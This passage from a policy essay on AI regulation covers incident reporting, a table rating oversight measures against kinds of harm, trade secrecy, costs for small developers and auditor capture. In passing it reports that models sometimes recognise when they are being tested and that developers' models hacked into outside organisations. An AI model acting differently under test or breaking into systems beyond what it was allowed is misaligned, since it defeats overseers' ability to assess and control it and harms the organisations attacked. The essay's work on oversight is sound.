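Regulators concerned with harmful behaviour can examine what the model does and skip most of the steps in disclosure. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

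Tests and incident reports make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A test can find a problem before anyone gets hurt, but models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic's assessment did not predict what Mythos 5 would do. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but it describes real behaviour. It is closer to the mine safety records than to a training data summary, because it records an event that matters in itself.

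Companies may still under-report incidents. If one developer reports 20 and another reports two, the first may be more dangerous or may have better monitoring. Regulators can reduce this problem by defining incidents precisely and punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office sent requests to both companies after their models hacked into outside organisations, because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If it does not, closing that gap would be more useful than adding another heading to the training data template.

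An incident is also a good reason to demand training information. To explain the specific failure, investigators could ask what the developer rewarded during training, which data it had added since the previous version and what it had filtered out. The developer could answer confidentially.

### Which measures suit which harms

The ratings in the table are judgements about how much each measure could help if a government enforced it properly.

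| Measure | Copyright and privacy | Bias and illegal content | Dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour | Works without public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better public documents | Moderate | Weak | Very weak | No |
| Regulators' access | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| Independent audits | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, if auditors test the model | Yes |
| Researchers' access | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Yes, though researchers publish findings |
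| Membership queries | Strong | Very weak | Very weak | Yes |
| Subpoenas and presumptions | Strong for copyright | Very weak | Very weak | Yes |
| Rules on conduct | Strong | Strong for illegal content | Moderate | Yes |
| Testing and incident reports | Weak | Strong for bias | Strong | Yes |

Of these measures, only better public documents depend entirely on publication, but public summaries can make some of the others easier. A publisher could use a domain list to form the good-faith belief it needs for a subpoena, and researchers can start with a named dataset.

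### Secrets, small developers and captured auditors

Trade secrecy is a serious objection to publishing every source but a much weaker one to confidential access. Drug regulators routinely examine manufacturing secrets without publishing them. Each extra person who sees a dataset adds some risk of a leak, so it would make sense to let more people run approved searches on the data than copy it. xAI's complaint that California is taking its property also depends on rivals being able to read what it discloses.

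Small developers have a stronger objection to the cost. A $2 million audit would take 0.01% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 40% if it earns $5 million. Shen and colleagues warn against burdening small companies without changing what large ones do. Filling in a template seems affordable, since small open developers have produced some of the best EU summaries. Audits, secure research facilities and lawsuits are much more expensive, so lawmakers could limit these to developers above a certain size. Rules against illegal content should apply to all developers, because a small company's model can spread it too.

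Random assignment would not fully prevent capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Auditors may have worked for an AI developer or hope to join one, no matter who assigns them. Regulators recruit from the same small group of experts and face the same problem. Repeat tests help because they check an auditor's results regardless of motive. A regulator could also publish how often repeat tests confirmed each auditor's findings, which would reveal nothing about any developer's data.
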